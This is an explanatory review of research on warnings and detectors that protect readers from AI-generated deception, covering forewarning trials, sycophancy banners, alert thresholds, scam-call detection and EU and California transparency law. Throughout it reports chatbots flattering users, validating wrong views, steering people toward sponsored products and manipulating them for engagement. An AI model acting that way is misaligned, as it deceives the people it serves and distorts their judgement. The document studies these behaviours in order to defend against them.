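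In the second experiment, telling people the model's aim added almost nothing. A general warning reduced movement by 3.2 points, and one that also disclosed the model's side reduced it by 3.5. The experiment could have missed a real difference of two or three points. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt DISARM's approach, which puts a lot of effort into revealing hidden aims. Most of the protection might come from knowing that the other party may be trying to persuade you, whatever their aim.

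### What a detector has to beat

A detector should therefore have to do better than a general warning, which costs almost nothing, requires no access to anyone's messages, and cannot falsely accuse a particular writer.

If the 48% reduction that Orchinik and Rand found also applied to the people in the DISARM trial, a fixed notice would have cut their belief shift from 15.3 points to about 8. DISARM cut it to 3.3, so the flawless detector would account for fewer than 5 points of the 12-point reduction. If a notice removes only a quarter of the shift, the detector would account for about 8 points. The topics, models and participants all differed between the studies, so this is only a rough guide to how much of DISARM's success might have come from its opening notice that the chatbot could be manipulative.

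No trial here has directly compared a detector with a general warning of this kind. DISARM's control group got no warning, and Orchinik and Rand did not use a detector. AI Watchdog's trial comes closest, because its briefings taught people about dark patterns without examining any text. People followed steered recommendations about six percentage points less often with dismissable alerts than with the plain briefing. But the published spread of the results implies that the true difference could be from about 4 points in favour of the briefing to 17 in favour of the alerts. Detecting a six-point difference reliably would take roughly 170 people per group instead of the trial's 30.

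A detector has an advantage over a fixed notice because it can stay silent when a text is honest. But every chatbot in the DISARM and AI Watchdog trials was manipulative, so neither trial tested whether people with a detector would trust an honest chatbot more than a dishonest one.

### Where general warnings fail

General warnings do not always work. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with 1,223 people that used a misleading article written by AI. The article influenced people's reasoning whether they believed a person or an AI had written it.

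The researchers tested a disclaimer that AI-generated information may be misleading, like those on many real platforms. They also tested "inoculation", which here meant discrediting AI as a source before people read the article. The disclaimer made no difference. The inoculation lowered people's trust in AI-generated information in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the article they read. This leaves readers more suspicious of accurate AI text but still misled by inaccurate text.

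Debunking, or correcting the misinformation after people had read it, worked better. It reduced the misinformation's influence, and combining it with the inoculation eliminated that influence. A detector could supply such a correction only if it checked facts, not just authorship.

Warnings have also not worked well against *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to flatter and agree with people even when they are wrong. People rarely notice sycophancy as it happens, according to research cited in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026). PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which people tended to see a sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and a disagreeable one as highly biased, which the researchers called a "blindness to sycophantic AI". A warning ought to be useful if people can't see the problem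 themselves.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, put this to the test with 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real dispute from their own life with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had told it to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner above the chat, and the others saw one of three:

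- a statement that the chatbot was an AI
- the same, plus a warning that it might agree with and validate them even when they were wrong
- both of these, plus a statement that such behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise or make amends.

The first banner had no detectable effect. The two sycophancy warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither warning made them significantly less sure that they had been in the right or significantly more willing to repair the relationship.

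Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic AI but not how much it influences them. Their evidence is good for willingness to make amends, where the estimated effects were close to zero. It is weaker for people's belief that they had been in the right, where the two warnings had estimated effects of 0.08 and 0.09, not far below the 0.11 that counted as a change in perceived objectivity. The confidence intervals for this belief also include effects of up to about 0.2, and the researchers had decided beforehand that anything above 0.15 would matter. The safest reading is that these warnings had a small effect rather than none.

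### Why some warnings work and others do not

Nobody has tested why the results differ so much, so the explanations below are proposals.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works through feelings that a warning does not change. Their warning banners lowered trust, but people felt just as understood, validated and cared for. They cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people who recognised it as insincere. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters its users but doubt that it has flattered *them*.

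Another possibility is that warnings mainly help people keep their initial position. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the model usually argued against the participant's own view, and anyone who became suspicious could keep that view. DISARM's users could resist by leaving their first rating unchanged, and AI Watchdog's users could mostly resist by declining a suggestion. A sycophantic chatbot takes its users' side, so to resist it they must give up a comfortable belief about themselves. A warning gives them a reason to distrust the chatbot, but they may still think they were right all along.

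A 2026 experiment by Marvel and Ju, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, also fits this explanation. In it, warnings did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. Warnings did work in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, which were also about politics, but there the model usually disagreed with people. If the explanation is right, general warnings protect people least from text they already want to believe.

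Readers may also need accurate information to replace the misleading information. Someone who learns that an article's source is unreliable still has only that article's account of what happened. This would explain why Spearing and colleagues' correction worked when their disclaimer did not. According to PsyPost, sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme mainly by presenting one-sided facts, while their flattery mainly made people enjoy the conversation. A banner about flattery would not supply the facts the chatbot left out.

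If so, a notice that the bike-lane article may be one-sided would protect readers less than the earlier accident figures would.

The wording may matter as well. Orchinik and Rand's warning gave the AI a possible motive, while a standard disclaimer mentions only that the AI may be wrong. People might discount an adviser with an agenda more than one who sometimes makes mistakes. But Spearing and colleagues also used an article, while Orchinik and Rand used live conversations about politics, so any of these differences could explain the contrast.

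### Whether warnings also blunt honest persuasion

Warnings that help people keep their existing beliefs do harm when those beliefs are wrong. If a clinic's leaflet correcting a myth about blood pressure is written by AI, a warning that makes all AI text less persuasive would make the leaflet less likely to change the mind of a patient who believes the myth.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) offers the most direct evidence on whether warnings protect readers. Americans who believed a conspiracy theory each discussed it with an AI model that argued against it using evidence. In the standard version, 333 people lowered their belief by an average of 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers told another 132 people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and these people lowered their belief by an average of 9.1 points.

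That difference could easily be chance, and the study was too small to reliably detect differences of less than about six or seven points between groups. But Costello and colleagues estimated a probability of at least 97% that the forewarned group kept at least half of the standard effect. Forewarning therefore seems to have reduced this honest persuasion by less than the 48% that Orchinik and Rand found for political persuasion.

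Other results from the study suggest a reason. Belief fell by only 3.8 points when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without using facts or reasoned arguments, but by 11.6 when they told it to inform people without trying to persuade them. If the evidence caused most of the change in belief, people could be suspicious of the AI's motives and still find its evidence convincing. A warning that makes readers examine arguments more closely should weaken bad arguments more than good ones.

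However, the two warnings differed. Costello and colleagues disclosed only that the AI would try to change people's minds, while Orchinik and Rand also warned that AI can manipulate people and present facts selectively. The harsher warning might have weakened the honest conversations more. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same warning before honest and dishonest persuasion on the same subject.

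Several trials also measured trust in AI, as a sign of whether warnings spread suspicion too widely.

- In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the warning lowered general trust in AI by 0.8 points out of 100, which was not significantly different from zero.
- In the AI Watchdog trial, trust in AI did not differ significantly between the groups afterwards, but the groups were small.
- In the DISARM trial, trust in AI assistants fell in both groups. The belief that they have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had used DISARM. But everyone gave these final ratings after learning that the agent had manipulated them, so the fall was not all due to the warnings.
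- Spearing and colleagues' inoculation did lower trust in AI-generated information, as they intended.

A small loss of trust would probably do little harm to honest persuasion. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that the AI's arguments reduced conspiracy belief by about 2 points more for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Even people with fairly low trust lowered their belief by more than 10 points. If losing trust has the same effect as never having had it, the drop that Orchinik and Rand measured would reduce the effect of an honest AI's arguments by about a tenth of a point.

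A questionnaire about AI in general is an indirect measure, because someone may trust AI as much as before and still dismiss an honest message that carries a warning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a review of 33 experiments, with 37,075 people, in which teaching people about manipulation in advance improved their discernment without making them distrust everything. Those experiments mostly used fixed texts and images, not conversations. In five other studies they cite, such training helped people recognise emotional manipulation, but it helped them tell true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

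For detectors, false alarms are probably the greater danger to honest persuasion, because each one discredits a particular message that deserves belief. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a controlled test of continuous monitoring in which a monitor's errors turned people away from accurate content. The AI Watchdog trial did not measure how the classifier's false alarms affected people's trust in harmless replies.

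## Building a reading assistant: when to warn, what to show and who runs it

A reading assistant is a detector that checks text for a particular reader, plus whatever it shows that reader. Its designers have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each deception caught. The choice depends partly on where the detector runs, because that determines what evidence it has and whether it can warn the reader in time.

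### Where the detector runs

| Place | Evidence it has | Evidence it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Posts from many accounts, with their timing and history | What its users read and hear elsewhere |
| Browser extension | Every page the reader opens | The sender's messages to other people |
| Beside a chat window | The whole conversation | The chatbot's instructions and reasoning |
| Phone or mail filter | The message and the sender's number or address | What the sender told the reader through other channels |
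| Assistant that reads and summarises | Everything the reader gives it | The sender's aim and private records |

A platform has the best evidence for catching campaigns, because it can pool hundreds of posts from one account or notice fifty new accounts making the same complaint within an hour. One platform-run system already in use is X's Community Notes. In an outside test, raters found AI-written notes about as helpful as human-written ones. But notes usually take hours to appear.

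A browser extension can work across the sites a reader visits. Poonsiriwong and colleagues review several earlier tools that point out dark patterns on web pages. One of them, Dark Pita, explained what a dark pattern was for and let users change that part of the page. Its developers tried it with 15 people for two weeks but did not measure whether it changed the participants' decisions. Evaluations of the other tools mostly measured what users had learned or how useful they found the tool.

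A detector that runs beside a chat window can track a chatbot's aim as it develops over many replies. AI Watchdog worked this way, though it ran in a controlled web page that imitated a browser extension. SHIELD, a similar system for companion chatbots, warns about manipulative attempts to keep users engaged, but its developers tested it on synthetic, single-turn conversations.

Mail filters can act before the reader sees a message, as spam filters do. An assistant that summarises mail goes further, because it replaces the text. After a mistaken warning, the reader can still read the message and disagree, but if the assistant wrongly leaves a message out of its summary, the reader never learns of the mistake and can't report it. Such an assistant should at least list what it left out.

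### The threshold for a warning

Suppose the detector puts the probability that a text is deceptive at *p*. Let C_fp be the cost of a wrong flag and C_fn the cost of a miss. Flagging the text has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)C_fp, and staying silent has an expected cost of *p*C_fn. Flagging is therefore better when

*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

If a miss does four times as much harm as a wrong flag, the probability threshold for a warning is 0.2. If they do equal harm, it is 0.5. For a public accusation of lying, where a wrong flag might do nine times as much harm as a miss, it is 0.9. The same assistant might reasonably use a low threshold for a private note to its owner and a high one for anything other people will see.

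With a threshold of 0.2, about four in five of the least certain flags will be wrong. The threshold is still the right choice if we have weighed the harm of false warnings against the harm of missed ones correctly. Under the same weighting, the detector in the opening example, whose flags were correct about half the time, would easily be worth using.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities. Of all the texts that the detector scores at 0.2, about one in five should turn out to be deceptive. A model's stated confidence is often poorly calibrated, so developers have to check it against texts already known to be deceptive or honest, and check again when the text generators change.

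The rule also assumes that a correct flag prevents the harm. If only a third of correct flags change what the reader does, a flag prevents only a third as much harm on average. C_fn then counts as 4/3 of C_fp instead of four times as much, and the threshold rises from 0.2 to about 0.43. (This treats the cost of a wrong flag as fixed, which is reasonable for an interruption. A wrong flag that readers ignore does less harm to the writer.)

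### How many warnings a reader will heed

In an invented example, someone receives 200 texts a day. The detector gives 26 of them high or middling probabilities and the rest very low ones. A miss again counts as four times as bad as a wrong flag.

| Probability of deception | Texts per day | Correct flags expected | Wrong flags expected | Net benefit, in units of C_fp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 7 |
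| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

All 26 texts are above the threshold, so the rule flags them all, for a total benefit of 18. Flagging only the top six gives a benefit of 13, so the other 20 alerts, 15 of them wrong, add only 5. If those extra alerts lead the reader to ignore more than about one alert in seven, it would have been better to show only six alerts, provided the reader heeded them all.

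One way to build this into the rule is to charge every alert, right or wrong, for the attention it uses. If that charge is λ, the threshold becomes

(C_fp + λ) / (C_fp + C_fn).

With λ at half the cost of a wrong flag, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and the 20 doubtful texts drop out.

If a reading assistant can show only a fixed number of alerts a day, it should show them on the texts where a warning is expected to prevent the most harm, which are not always the texts most likely to be deceptive. For example, a message with a one-in-ten chance of costing someone their savings should take priority over a hotel review that is almost certainly fake.

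People are likely to tire of alerts. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research on computer-security warnings in which people paid less attention to a warning as it was repeated, though varying its appearance slowed the decline. They also cite a brain-imaging study of warnings that interrupted people in the middle of a task. The warnings competed with the task for attention, and people often disregarded them, but did so much less when the same warnings appeared at a quieter moment. An assistant could therefore wait until the reader has finished a page, unless the reader is about to act.

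When the reader *is* about to act, a stronger interruption may be justified. In another experiment they cite, interfaces that briefly blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. AI Watchdog repeatedly blocked people by requiring written replies, which gave no clear benefit. These results are compatible if blocking works when it is rare. A sensible design would reserve blocking for steps that are hard to undo, such as sending money or a password.

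AI Watchdog's dismissable alerts worked despite being frequent, but people used the tool for only one session, when it was new to them, so we can't tell from this result whether they would still pay attention to the alerts after a month.

### Scam calls and messages

Warning about scams is probably the best use for a reading assistant. The harm is usually financial, and the reader has a safe next step that works whether or not the warning is right. Someone who gets a call claiming to be from their bank can hang up and ring the number on the back of their card. If the call was genuine, the check has only taken a few minutes. Readers have no equally simple way to respond to a warning on a news article.

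Timing matters more for a call than for an article. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, proposed having a language model assess a caller's intent during the call and warn the user immediately. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) describes StreamFraudNet, a research prototype that works from speech and gives each stretch of a call a risk score.

StreamFraudNet made useful predictions before calls ended, but the study did not measure how long after the start of the fraud they came. An alert is useless if it arrives after the victim has read out a security code. The developers trained the system only on labels for whole calls, so a high score at one moment doesn't establish that the caller said something fraudulent just then. A comparison network scored higher than StreamFraudNet at every point tested.

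The English test used scripted dialogues and synthetic voices, which lack the interruptions, background noise and regional accents of real calls. A second test used conversations in Mandarin. The system ran faster than real time on server hardware, but the study did not show that it could run on a phone. These limits don't discredit the approach, but we still don't know how many real victims such a system would protect, or how often it would interrupt a genuine call, such as one from a hospital.

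The threshold rule can produce too many scam warnings. Suppose a wrong alert wastes time worth £2 and a correct one saves £500 on average. The threshold is then 2/502, or about 0.4%. If one unknown caller in a hundred is a scammer, every unknown call is above the threshold before anyone has spoken. The rule would put the same warning on all of them, and people would soon stop noticing it. Because attention is limited, a scam detector is useful mainly for saving the warning for the few calls that most need one.

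### What to show

What an assistant displays matters even when the detector is right. The table shows what an assistant could display beside the bike lane article, with the closest evidence from readers.

| Display | For the bike-lane article | Closest evidence from readers |
|---|---|---|
| Score | "80% likely to mislead" | Bare true-or-false verdicts changed beliefs, even when they were wrong |
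| Named technique, phrase highlighted | "Selective evidence", beside the three accidents | DISARM's error-free tags, shown with other warnings, greatly reduced belief shift |
| Question | "How many accidents were there before?" | Questions improved discernment more than explanations did |
| Counter-argument | The case that the lane made the street safer | Debate beat a single adviser in several experiments |
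| Source check | The record of nine earlier accidents | Corrections reduced the influence of a misleading article |
| Neutral rewrite | The same facts in plainer words | None of these trials tested it |

A score is compact, but it gives the reader nothing to check and is easy to misread. Naming the technique at least directs the reader to particular words, but it may not be enough when the text serves a hidden interest. In a shopping experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, fewer than one in four participants noticed that they were being steered toward sponsored products, and explicit "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the steering's effect.

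Questions, which AI Watchdog also used, do less damage than verdicts when the assistant is wrong, because a question like "How many accidents were there before?" is fair to ask of an honest article too. In the experiment behind the table's entry, questions did better than both causal explanations and no feedback.

Counter-arguments are useful when both sides of a dispute have evidence, but a model can write a fluent case against a true claim as easily as against a false one. In the debate experiments, the judges were there to weigh both sides, but many readers only want to know whether to believe an email.

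A source check is the most useful display for the bike-lane article because it supplies the fact the article left out. It has to be easy to use, because in five studies with 731 people, also cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. A link to the relevant line in the accident record would be easy enough to check, unlike a link to the council's 80-page transport plan.

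Neutral rewriting removes pressure without accusing anyone. But the bike-lane article might contain no loaded words, and a plainer version would mislead readers just as much. Rewriting the charity appeal would remove emotion that fits the situation. Rewriting also risks adding mistakes, as the commercial tools for disguising AI text often did.

The form of an alert also matters. AI Watchdog's designers chose an animated dog partly because people learn to overlook text banners, and because making the adviser humanlike would have used one of the tricks it was meant to expose. Factually, another system they describe, delivers live fact-checks through discreet signals the user can feel.

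### Who should run it

Missed deception mostly harms the reader, while much of the harm from a wrong flag falls on an honest writer. A firm that sells protection to readers will therefore be tempted to set the warning threshold too low, and one that earns money from the text will be tempted to set it too high.

The company that runs the generator has the most evidence. It can read the operator's prompt, examine the model's activations and test for its own watermark. It can also fix the generator, which protects every user. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after the chatbot began excessively validating users' harmful or delusional statements. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that manipulative behaviour can come from optimising a chatbot for engagement or sales. A company has little reason to warn customers about behaviour that makes it money. It can also tell little about text from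 a competitor's model.

The argument for a separate monitor is that it would not share the chatbot company's incentives. An independent body could publish its error rates and hear complaints from writers. It would still need funding, and it would rarely have access to the operator's prompt. Readers would also have to trust it with what they read.

Platforms can act before most people see a post, and they have data on coordinated accounts that no outsider can match. But many sell advertising, so they benefit when a gripping falsehood keeps people scrolling. X's Community Notes limits the company's discretion by leaving the ratings to volunteers, but X still controls the algorithm that determines what counts as agreement.

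Of the possible operators, only a state can open platform data to researchers, pay for protection for people who would never buy it, and require every developer to mark text. Citizens can also vote out a government, but not a platform's owner. The danger of abuse is greatest just before an election, when a governing party has a strong incentive to label the opposition's leaflets manipulative. Pro-government influencers in Hungary used a fake commercial detector against an opposition document, and an official detector could have done far more damage. States can provide most of the benefit by setting legal duties and testing detectors, without judging individual texts.

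Software on the reader's own device offers the most privacy. That matters for chats, which 82% of people in one survey rated as sensitive or highly sensitive. AI Watchdog used an open-weight classifier so that a later version could run locally, but in the experiment conversations went to the researchers' server. The classifier had 70 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary phone. A smaller one would probably make more mistakes. Fact-checking also requires searches, and a search for "polling station closed early" reveals something about what the user is reading. One compromise is to screen texts on the device and send out only the claim that needs checking.

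Local software also makes it easier for deceivers to test their drafts against the detector in private.

### Unequal errors and the power to define manipulation

A low average false positive rate can hide a high one for a particular group. Suppose one group writes a tenth of all honest texts. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of that group's honest texts and about 1.1% of everyone else's would still have an overall false positive rate of only 2%. Early authorship detectors had this problem with people writing in a second language. A scam detector trained on synthetic voices might have it with regional accents. Whoever runs an assistant should publish error rates for such groups separately.

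Political views need a different test, because nobody can say in advance how often each side deceives. One option is to write matched pairs of texts that use the same techniques and equally good evidence for opposite policies. A fair detector should flag both texts in a pair equally often. Matching the evidence is difficult, and people on each side will dispute it, but publishing the pairs would at least let them check the texts themselves.

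Even a detector that passes this test depends on somebody's definition of manipulation. If the definition includes any image chosen to upset people, it covers an animal charity's photographs of a slaughterhouse and a health department's pictures of a smoker's lungs. A definition limited to false claims excludes both, along with the bike-lane article. If millions of people used the same assistant, they would all see the same definition applied to everything they read.

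Some people will want a common definition of "manipulative", because writers can then learn the rules and contest a flag. Others will want each reader to choose, because the assistant is supposed to protect the reader's own judgement. But readers who set their own rules may filter out their opponents, as Barnes feared. A third view is that no assistant should use the word at all. There are good reasons to take this view while trained people still disagree about the label. An assistant can still report specific faults, such as a false deadline, and leave the moral judgement to the reader.

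### Legal duties in the EU and California

Current laws say more about where text came from than about whether it deceives. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act does ban some AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques in ways likely to cause significant harm, but it does not give readers a warning. The duties closest to a reading assistant are in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains them:

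- Companies that provide chatbots must ensure that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it. There are exceptions, including source code and standard editing.
- Organisations and professionals that use AI to write published text informing the public on matters of public interest must label it clearly. They need not do so if the text has had human review or editorial control.

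The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, gives providers until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty for generators that were on the market before 2 August 2026. Fines under Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The human reviewer has to examine the substance, so a spell-check doesn't count. The clinic could publish its leaflet without a visible label because a nurse had checked it, but the chatbot's provider would still have to mark the text. An AI-written version of the bike-lane article could also go unlabelled if an editor had properly reviewed it, even if the editor missed the omission. The man who lied about the polling station would not have to label his post even if a chatbot had written it, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use.

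California's AI Transparency Act became operative on the same day, 2 August 2026. SB 1000, which amended the Act, took effect on 30 September, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). It extends the Act from generators with more than a million monthly users to nearly all those publicly accessible in the state. Their providers must embed hidden disclosures in images, video and audio where technically feasible. They must also offer a free "disclosure verification tool", previously called an "AI detection tool" in the Act.

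The new name is more accurate, because the tool covers only content from the provider's own system. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, companies whose systems generate text can fall under the Act, but its duties concern only images, video and audio. The tool therefore doesn't have to cover text, so it doesn't help a Californian check a suspicious email.

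SB 1000's privacy rules would suit a reading assistant. Providers may not collect, keep or share personal information from the tool's users, or from what they submit, beyond what compliance strictly requires.

An earlier amendment, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), adds more duties from 1 January 2027. Social media sites, search engines and other platforms with more than two million monthly users will have to check content for standard provenance data, meaning embedded information about its origin, and let users inspect that data. Websites that offer generators for download may not knowingly offer any that omit the required disclosures. Violations cost $5,000 each, and every day counts as a separate violation.
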